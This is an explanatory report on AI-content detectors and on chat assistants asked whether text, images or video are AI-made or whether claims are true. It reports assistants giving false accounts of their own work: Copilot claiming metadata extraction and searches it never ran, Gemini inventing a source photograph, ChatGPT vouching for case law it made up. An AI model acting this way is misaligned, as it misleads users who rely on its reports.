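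Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reported after the Liang study that its false-flag rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, its suggested minimum length. Most detectors set a minimum. In a separate test by Jabarian and Imas on passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero missed 20% of the restaurant reviews that Gemini wrote, and Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of those that people wrote. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short, which is arguably the best response.

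In Epoch AI's imitation test, the detectors had trouble because the models had moved away from their default style, not because of the length of the passages. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated a particular author. Software that disguises AI text can also defeat detectors. A detector's record on plain AI text therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will catch someone who is trying to avoid detection.

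A new model can cause the same trouble without anyone intending it. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each one to a list of key points, then rewrite it from the list. They trained their own classifiers on the results and set the thresholds to flag 1% of human abstracts.

Classifiers trained on a model's rewrites caught nearly all of that model's rewrites. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier models still worked fairly well on most new models, but they failed badly on two. They caught 26.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5. They caught 99.2% of the rewrites from Meta's Llama 4, but only 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, the first openly released model in Meta's next family. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from any OpenAI model from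 GPT-5 onwards.

Differences in vocabulary probably explain this. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each model used each word, and found that the more two models differed, the less well a detector trained on one worked on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). The vocabularies of GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from those of their predecessors. Classifiers trained on the latest OpenAI models also missed almost all of the older GPT-4's rewrites. A company that updates its detector for new models has to keep testing it on old ones, because people still submit text that old models wrote.

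To cover every model at once, Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 classifiers and counted a flag from any of them. This caught at least 98% of each model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Anyone who runs an essay through several detectors and acts on the worst result is doing much the same thing. A single classifier trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

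Pangram makes the second kind of trade-off. Version 3.3.2, which Epoch AI tested, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of AI rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Its "AI-generated" verdict on an abstract was therefore very reliable, but its "human" verdict was not. Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better.

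### Images, video and audio

An image detector is usually a classifier trained on camera photographs and generated pictures. Some of what it learns to detect is visible, such as deformed hands and teeth, but much of it is not. *EditTrack* (2025) mentions inconsistent noise and unnatural textures as typical traces. A camera sensor adds slight random grain to a photograph. A generator instead computes every pixel, and the final stage of that computation can leave faint regular patterns.

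These patterns differ between generators, so a detector can do very well on one and poorly on another. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compared 12 detectors and retrained versions. One of them, B-Free, scored 98.9% on early versions of Stable Diffusion, but 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5 and 72.1% on GPT-Image-2, two newer generators from OpenAI. None of the 12 scored above 76.4% on GPT-Image-2.

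Ordinary sharing also damages the evidence. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which contains many of the traces. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on GPT-Image-2 pictures containing a lot of text, and tested the best one, NPR, on pictures damaged in three ways. Blurring the pictures had almost no effect on NPR's accuracy, shrinking them reduced it, and JPEG compression reduced it most.

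Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes that the real and generated pictures in GenImage, a standard collection for training and testing, have been compressed by different amounts. A detector can then score well by recognising the file format, but fail once a social network has compressed every picture the same way. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) compared 11 trained detectors and found that most recent ones had nearly perfect scores on the standard tests, but most did clearly worse on pictures that platforms had compressed and resized. A vendor's accuracy figure from clean files may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on a picture from a group chat.

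Video detectors are less mature. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes one that examines single frames, the balance of coarse and fine detail in them, and how pixels move from one frame to the next. It did well on generators from its training data and reached 86% on one outside that data. But according to the paper, it needs significant improvement on Sora, Veo and Jimeng, the generators people were most likely to encounter. Small differences in how a video is generated can matter too. On another public collection, the detector scored 97.03% on one category of Stable Video clips and only 36.61% on clips that Stable Video Diffusion had animated from a still picture.

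Most people use finished products, not research models. The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots for Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (February 2026). Many of the tools recognised a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, but they had more trouble with an invented view of a seaport, perhaps because some companies train their detectors mainly on faces to catch fraud. Only a few could analyse video, and their results were mixed.

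The tools did better with sound. Seven of them could check audio, and the best two, Sensity and Resemble.ai, identified AI voices and music with high confidence even after heavy alteration. They also recognised the real voices. When a reporter read an AI-written text aloud, all the detectors correctly classified the recording as real because the voice was human, but this result doesn't show who wrote the text.

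Thompson found that the detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones. A few months later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, got a less comforting result in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). NewsGuard took 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth. It had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one that changed its meaning, such as by showing a missile hitting a ship. It then tested all 45 images with the free or cheapest version of five detectors, counting a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

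| Detector | Authentic photos flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | unclear |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

Together, the tools wrongly flagged authentic photographs in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.3%). NewsGuard reports Hive's result on heavy edits inconsistently, as both nine of 15 and 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15. With either figure, the two tools that flagged no authentic photographs also missed the most heavy edits.

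The rates for single tools are rough because the test used only 15 photographs. A detector that wrongly flagged none of them could still wrongly flag up to about 20% of similar photographs. The pictures probably made this test harder than the one in the New York Times. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, high contrast and blur can all cause false flags, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. People also have strong motives to dismiss pictures from conflict zones as fake.

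### Where "AI-made" begins

At least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images, so someone who tried a second detector would often have got a conflicting verdict. Some of the disagreement is error, but some arises because the tools are designed to flag different things.

ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the company classifies a real photograph as AI-manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model is meant to flag only images that are fully generated or heavily edited. Both companies were therefore right by their own definitions when ScamAI flagged a photograph with AI-enhanced lighting and Sightengine passed it. The tools do not show how much editing makes them label an image "AI-generated", and the industry has no agreed threshold.

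A threshold for AI editing that matched what people want to know would be hard to set, because detectors respond to traces of processing. An AI tool may redraw every pixel just to brighten a picture, while changing the flag on an aircraft may alter only a small patch but can make the picture false. In the New York Times test, most detectors did not flag an altered photograph of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, which the White House had posted.

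The opposite mistake, labelling a real video as AI-generated, can lend support to a false rumour. During the war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X uploaded it to Hive, which returned a 96.9% probability of AI generation, and some of them presented the result as proof that he was dead. NewsGuard confirmed that the video was authentic by comparing it with other pictures and videos of the same café. A filter or light edit seems to have blurred the background slightly, which was apparently enough to produce the high score. Hive may well have detected a real trace of editing, but its label implied that the footage of Netanyahu was fabricated.

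Some researchers instead judge an edit by whether it changes the picture's meaning. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines how social media platforms label AI content, counts a picture as manipulated if someone has added or removed people or objects in a way that changes what it conveys, or has replaced a face. The rule applies whether they used AI or Photoshop. The paper takes its examples from the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The rule is sensible for a person who can compare the picture with the original, but a detector has only the one file and can't determine what has changed.

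The same problem arises with text. In some of the public test collections that Desai and colleagues used, human writing counts as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. The lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. Because these definitions differ so much, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on those texts.

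Two 2026 studies show how much the choice of definition can change the results. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts. Neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero had flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013–15, but after the rewrite Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023–25, the rates were 80% and 49%. Saha and colleagues had models polish peer reviews that researchers had written in 2017 or earlier. Pangram labelled only 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%.

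The results are less contradictory than they look, because the two studies prompted the models and scored the detectors differently. Karr and colleagues asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human, and they counted any score of 0.5 or more as a detection. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, discarded reviews that had grown by more than a quarter, and counted only the label "AI", not "Mixed". How a user treats "Mixed" can matter as much as the choice of detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-flag rate rose about tenfold when "Mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI, and Pangram's also rose considerably when "Mixed" counted.

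A university that lets students polish their prose with AI but not generate it would need a detector that can tell polished text from generated text, and neither study found one. The verdict can also depend on how a person asks for help. In the peer-review study, "AI" verdicts were significantly more common when the prompt did not tell the model to preserve the content, or when the reviewer uploaded the paper along with the draft review. The model then sometimes added points that were not in the draft.

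## Asking an assistant whether something was made by AI

Many people ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok whether something was made by AI instead of using a watermark reader or detector. The answer may come from a hidden watermark, a web search or only the model's impression of the content, and it can read much the same in all three cases.

### Where the answer comes from

An assistant is a language model inside a larger program that can give the model tools. When someone uploads a picture and asks whether AI made it, the model may call a watermark reader. The program runs the reader and adds the result to the conversation, and the model bases its reply on that result. The reply can be as reliable as the reader if the model calls it and reports the result correctly.

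The assistant may instead search the web for earlier appearances of the picture. A reverse image search does this by turning colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looking for matches. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that most assistants in a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism described the picture in words and searched for those words, rather than matching the image itself. One ChatGPT model confused a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco with one shelled in Ukraine, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because somebody in the photograph wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

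The Tow Center gave seven models ten genuine press photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Across 280 queries, only 14 answers had the right place, date and photographer. Every model also labelled at least one of the photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so with six. GPT-5 labelled a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated, and its stated reason was that a thorough search had not found the picture in reputable news outlets.

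An assistant that uses neither a tool nor a search can offer only an impression. Its reply does not reliably show whether it used either, because the model generates the description of its method in the same way as the rest of the text. When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot reported that it had extracted metadata, which the file did not contain, and run the picture through three image search engines. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the photograph in Moscow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a milder case from January 2026, in which GPT-5.2 confidently reported that a video had no Content Credentials when it did.

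An assistant's interface can be more informative than its reply. When Schenk tested Gemini in July 2026, a graphic flashed up each time Gemini contacted its verification tool, but it was easy to miss and showed only that the tool had run.

### Whether a model can recognise its own writing

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for essays that students insisted were their own, and some of those students received a temporary grade of "incomplete" while the instructor reviewed the cases.

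His question assumed a memory that ChatGPT did not have. Within a single conversation, though, the software labels each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system (the developer's instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text under each label in turn and asked 25 open models who had written it. Only seven recognised the text as their own when it had the assistant label. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 under that label and at most 0.07 under the others.

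The text did not have to come from the model being tested, so these models were recognising the label rather than their own prose. The researchers confirmed this by editing the models' internal states. When they replaced the few values that carried the label, the models stopped claiming messages under their own label. The reverse edit made them claim some of the user's messages. An essay pasted into a chat arrives under the user's label, so where this kind of recognition works, it attributes the essay to the user, even if the model wrote it the day before.

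A model can also judge by style, which *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of self-awareness in language models, calls "amnesic" attribution because it involves no recall. G. (2026) tested how well this works in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, read one-sentence news summaries and judged whether it had written them. It claimed its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and human ones almost never. But it was about as confident in claiming summaries by its base model, the version before chat training. When Llama wrote summaries as a pirate and then judged them in its normal voice, the probability that it claimed them fell to 0.05.

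Llama was evidently recognising its default style. Such a test could wrongly flag a student who writes in that style, and would probably miss AI-generated text from a student who asked the model for slang.

A large model's predictions can differ subtly depending on whether it wrote the text it is reading. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared five chat models and found that each was more certain about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading any of the others'. More certain here means that the model concentrated its probabilities on fewer words. The effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and strongest at around 70 billion. However, when the researchers asked models outright whether someone else had written the start of their reply, the models' answers relied on a different internal mechanism. A model's answer to a question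 in a chat may therefore not draw on this difference in certainty at all.

Asking models outright whether they had written a text worked badly in the broadest test of this method. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, write 100 texts each at two lengths. Each model then judged whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts at each length. Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time, since each had written only a tenth of the texts.

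Some models denied writing nearly all of the texts, and others claimed far too many. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% that a model would get by claiming them all. GPT-5's stated reason for one denial was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which is sensible but provides no information about the text.

Bai and colleagues also had the models pick each text's author from a list of all ten models. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' explanations often associated good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because "gpt-5 isn't released yet".

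The wider research is divided on whether models can recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found some self-recognition and another in which models just picked the answer they thought best. Text does contain clues to its source, since *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that separately trained classifiers can attribute text to its source model with high accuracy, but an assistant answering a question in a chat is not such a classifier.

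### Asking whether any AI wrote a text

A teacher usually wants to know whether any AI wrote an essay, not whether one particular model did. That question is easier, and newer models answer it much better than older ones.

*Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) tested three assistants through their ordinary chat websites in May and June 2025. The test included 25 human texts on computing, all written before 2020, from textbooks, research papers and class materials. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 22 of the 25 as AI-generated, Gemini 2.5 Pro eight and Claude Sonnet 4 seven. All three recognised at least 92% of plain AI answers, but a high detection rate means little for a model that flags nearly everything. If half the essays in a pile were AI-generated, an "AI" verdict from GPT-4 Turbo would have raised the probability that a given essay was AI-generated from 50% to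 only about 53%.

Some of the checks failed when the AI producing the text was told to write less like an AI. GPT-4 Turbo detected none of the 25 answers that Gemini produced under this instruction, Claude detected four and Gemini itself detected one. The assistants' stated confidence didn't help identify wrong verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence averaged 89.9% when it was right and 89.1% when it was wrong.

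Newer models do much better on undisguised text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each write 1,000 texts and then judge all 15,000, along with 1,000 written by humans. The table groups the models by age.

| Models judging | Human texts flagged | Missed: texts by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed: texts by 2024–25 models | Missed: texts by 2026 models |
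|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 13.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 | 36.5% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The 2026 group includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its results fit the finding by Desai and colleagues that recent chat models can match Pangram, so some assistants' opinions of a text are better than guesses. The test was fairly easy, though, because nobody had told the generators to hide their style, and the human texts came from a public collection that the newer models may have seen in training.

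The study also weakens the idea that a model is the best judge of its own work. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) had found that models detected their own text better than other models' text. Yuan and colleagues tested more models and compared only generators of the same age. Four models were significantly better on their own text, three were significantly worse, and the rest showed no clear difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge overall, at 99.2%, but its accuracy fell to 94.2% on the set containing its own texts. Since it flagged almost no human writing, it must have missed about 11% of its own texts.

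An assistant's explanation does not help much in deciding whether to believe its verdict. Given the same GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 treated its detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated its predictable transitions and uniform tone as signs of a machine. Mixtral, one of the oldest models in the study, mentioned coherence in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly identified AI text and in 85.6% when it mistook AI text for human writing.

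### Pictures and video

Assistants have a worse record on pictures and video. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, January 2026) reports a NewsGuard test with 20 videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Each video illustrated a claim that NewsGuard had already found to be false. The testers used a free online tool to remove the moving logo that Sora put on its videos. They then uploaded each video to three assistants and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", for 40 tests per assistant. They also tested the versions with the logo.

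| Assistant | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo | Tests in which it disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0% | 10% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure. This is harsh when an assistant responds that it can't tell, but such responses were too rare to change the result much. ChatGPT and Gemini even claimed that news sources supported an invented scene of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", a nonexistent organisation, even though the Sora logo was plainly visible.

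Every video in the test was fake, so an assistant that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. In the Tow Center's test, which used only genuine photographs, assistants made the opposite error of calling genuine images AI-generated. Together, the tests suggest that the assistants of 2025 and early 2026 could not reliably tell genuine content from AI-generated content, although the tests involved different models and media.

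An assistant's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it has a detection tool. NewsGuard removed the visible marks from five pictures made by Google's own Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. Gemini could check those pictures for SynthID, but it had no such check for Sora's videos. OpenAI told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI ..." but did not explain why ChatGPT so rarely tells its users this.

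NewsGuard did not name the model versions. The Decoder presumed that they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, and OpenAI has discontinued Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the end date for the app and website and 24 September as the end date for programmers' access. Old Sora videos can still circulate, but nobody can now measure the failure rates again with the same generator and assistants.

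A later trial found similar mistakes. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the trial gives no error rate.

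OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the interface meant for programmers rather than the apps most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the picture or video files, which could well have affected the answers. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest.

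The retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the assistants could probably find Full Fact's published articles. Several had corrected themselves by citing those articles, and every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed its answer after the fact-check appeared. An assistant with web search can be useful once somebody else has checked a picture, but many people ask in the first hours after it appears.

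An assistant can correctly say that something was made by AI but give a wrong or incomplete account of its source. In October 2026, Novak used another account to ask Grok about a picture of Trump on a golf course that he had made with Grok. Grok replied that an image generator had "almost certainly" made it, and gave Flux and Midjourney as examples without mentioning Grok.

### When the chat garbles the tool's result

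An assistant can give a wrong reply even when its watermark reader works, because it still has to call the reader, match the result to the right file and describe it correctly. Gemini has failed at each of these steps.

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, a cabinet secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* reports that the outlet's reporters asked Gemini to check the tearful version for SynthID. Gemini replied that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in both the posted file and a cropped copy, and The Intercept published a story that relied on this answer.

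Google then said it could not reproduce the result, so the reporters asked again. The second reply did not mention SynthID. It described the picture as "an authentic photograph" and Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. According to a third reply, less than an hour later, SynthID had been used and Google's AI had not made the picture.

The second answer was wrong, since the White House did not dispute that someone had doctored the picture. The first and third answers can't both be right, and there was no public SynthID reader at the time to settle the matter. Google never explained the discrepancy. It repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first question, which the reporters had not saved.

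Six months later, Schenk found a fault that anyone could reproduce. He made a picture of a robot with Gemini and photographed a colleague with a phone, then made a short video of each. In four separate chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, and then did the same with its counterpart. Each time, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. It reported that a genuine photograph uploaded after the robot picture was watermarked, and that the robot picture uploaded after the photograph was not. The verification graphic appeared every time, so even a user who looked for it would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

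Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this. The same fault might explain The Intercept's third answer if the reporters had uploaded an unmarked picture earlier in that chat, but there is no evidence that they had.

Novak found a subtler problem in October, when he gave Gemini a picture he had made with Google's AI, showing Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Gemini correctly reported that the image was "artificially generated or edited", but added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak could find no such photograph. When he asked for it, Gemini gave him a link to a picture of the two men shaking hands.

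A SynthID mark cannot distinguish an edited photograph from an invented scene, and Gemini seems to have made up an explanation. This may do more harm than failing to detect the use of AI, because a user who already suspected the picture would have that suspicion confirmed and then have a reason to believe that the meeting on the golf course took place.

### Getting an answer worth keeping

Where a standalone verification tool exists, using it instead of an assistant avoids most of these failures. SynthID.com and OpenAI's verification site report on a file without a chat model rephrasing the result. OpenAI advises uploading one file at a time, and the original export if possible. Anyone who has to use an assistant is safer opening a new chat for each file, as Schenk recommended before Google's fix. This takes a few seconds and guards against similar faults that nobody has found yet.

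It also helps to ask the assistant which tool it ran and what the tool returned. The reply is not proof, since Copilot has invented searches, but an assistant that names no tool has probably given only an impression. If it names one, the user can often run the same check directly. For a web search, the user can open the links and look for the same picture, or run a reverse image search.

The Intercept's missing question shows why records matter. A useful record includes the file, the exact wording of the question, the full reply, the date and, where the app shows it, the model. A standalone reader makes such a record easier to keep. The sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation includes the time of the check and a separate line for each signal, with Content Credentials "detected" and SynthID "not_detected" in the same file. A chat reply that reduced this to "no watermark found" would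 be accurate but would leave out the file's signed record from OpenAI.

An assistant's judgment of whether a picture or video is AI-generated should count as no evidence either way unless it comes with a tool result or a source that the user can open. Text is an exception for some recent models, which have measured error rates on undisguised prose. Those rates apply only to the version tested and to similar texts, and a user of a free app may not know which model is answering. A teacher acting alone also has no standalone tool for reading text watermarks, so a trained detector with a known version and a published false-positive rate is a better choice than asking ChatGPT whether it wrote the essay.

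## Asking an assistant whether a text is accurate

A teacher who learns that AI wrote an essay still doesn't know whether its claims are true. To find out, the teacher has to compare them with sources, which an assistant with web search can do in about a minute. The results can be good when a person has already checked the same claim and published the evidence. But assistants have made serious mistakes when checking breaking news and sources that AI invented.

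### The steps of a fact-check

Early automated fact-checkers worked in stages, first picking out the claims in a text, then retrieving evidence, and finally judging each claim against it (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*). A current assistant can do all of this in one reply and give a verdict with links.

Suppose an assistant writes this paragraph about a real lawsuit:

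> Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. However, a federal appeals court ruled in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* (2019) that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for such claims.

A careful checker would split the paragraph into at least four claims and search for evidence on each. The best source is Castel (2023), *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the judge in Mata's case.

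| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mata sued Avianca after a cart hit his knee on a flight to New York | Castel's findings of fact | Supported |
| Avianca asked for dismissal because he had sued too late | Castel's findings of fact | Supported |
| A federal appeals court decided *Varghese* in 2019 | The appeals court's clerk confirmed that the decision is not authentic | False |
| *Varghese* ruled that bankruptcy pauses the time limit | There was no such ruling | False |

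Each step can go wrong. The paragraph only implies that *Varghese* exists, so a checker could overlook that claim, confirm the two about Mata and pass the whole text, even though its legal argument depends on an invented case.

When an assistant searches for sources to check a text, it may find text that AI wrote. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel attached a fake decision written by ChatGPT to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, at first copied in the decision's full text and added links to its citations of other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days.

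Propagandists plant such material deliberately. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten assistants whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated this as fact, and several linked to sites in a pro-Russian network. The claim came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice, as Desmarais describes in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*

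A source can also be real but not support the claim. The fake *Varghese* decision cites *In re Rimstat*, a real case, to support its argument about bankruptcy. Castel found that *Rimstat* concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule. A checker that confirmed only that the case existed would have accepted the citation.

With breaking news, there may be no reliable report yet, and the right verdict is then that the evidence is insufficient. Assistants often give a firmer one. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT wrongly matched it to footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv and supplied a street name, a date and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted it first. These details made the answer look better researched than "I don't know" would have.

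Someone checking a longer text can guard against some of these failures by asking the assistant to list every claim, including that each source exists, with a link and the supporting passage, but they still have to open the links.

### Asking ChatGPT about its own citations

A brief in a real lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, cited *Varghese*, a case ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for Mata, needed federal cases to support an argument about bankruptcy, but his firm's research service had limited access to them. He assumed ChatGPT was a "super search engine" and asked it for cases on his side, which it invented. A colleague filed the brief on 1 March 2023, and two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases.

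Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real too.

Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. In May he implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he submitted the cases. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the court threatened penalties, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel treated the change in his account as evidence of bad faith. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that Schwartz honestly tried to check the cases, but it does show that ChatGPT can vouch for a fake case.

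A model that is asked again has no new evidence unless it runs a search. It produces the second answer from the same weights as the first, and if the question comes in the same chat, the invented case is already part of the text it is continuing. A new chat removes the invented case but not the model's tendency to accept its own errors, which Jin and colleagues measured in their medical test. A different model may help, unless it is closely related to the first.

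Looking up the case is a check that doesn't depend on the model. The citation for *Varghese* pointed to page 1339 of volume 925 of a series of published court decisions, but the case there is *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. The docket number belonged to another unrelated case.

Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and couldn't find it, and Castel concluded that he had known this before at least one of his submissions. The failed search was good evidence that the case didn't exist, but Schwartz said he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case.

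### How courts and databases handle invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that discuss AI-invented material. By late December 2025 it contained about 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 by 4 June 2026. The database leaves out cases in which nobody noticed the invented material or no court wrote about it.

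UNC Law Library reports that people without lawyers account for about 60% of the American cases and lawyers for the other 40%. A New York federal judge ended one case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Courts have begun to require checks in advance. In late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that the legal authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement covers problems like the *Rimstat* citation, which a search for the case name would miss. In November the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit, which covers several western states, went further and required human review of every filing that uses AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI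 hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations. They keep the fake citations as part of the record but try not to link them to anything. However, an invented case may carry the citation of a real one, and both databases have occasionally linked the fake name to the real case. In June 2026 Lexis was also planning to label each suspected invention by type, such as a fictional case, a fake quotation or a fictional ruling attributed to a real case.

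Automated citation checkers, such as the one Charlotin built, can do an initial check, but a lawyer still has to open the case and read the passage. A legal research assistant that retrieves documents before answering isn't a substitute for doing this. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading products of this kind invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of answers.

### Audits of assistants on the news

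News is harder to check than court citations because no single register lists every event. The two best-known audits of assistants on the news show high error rates, but neither measures exactly how often assistants answer wrongly when asked "is this true?"

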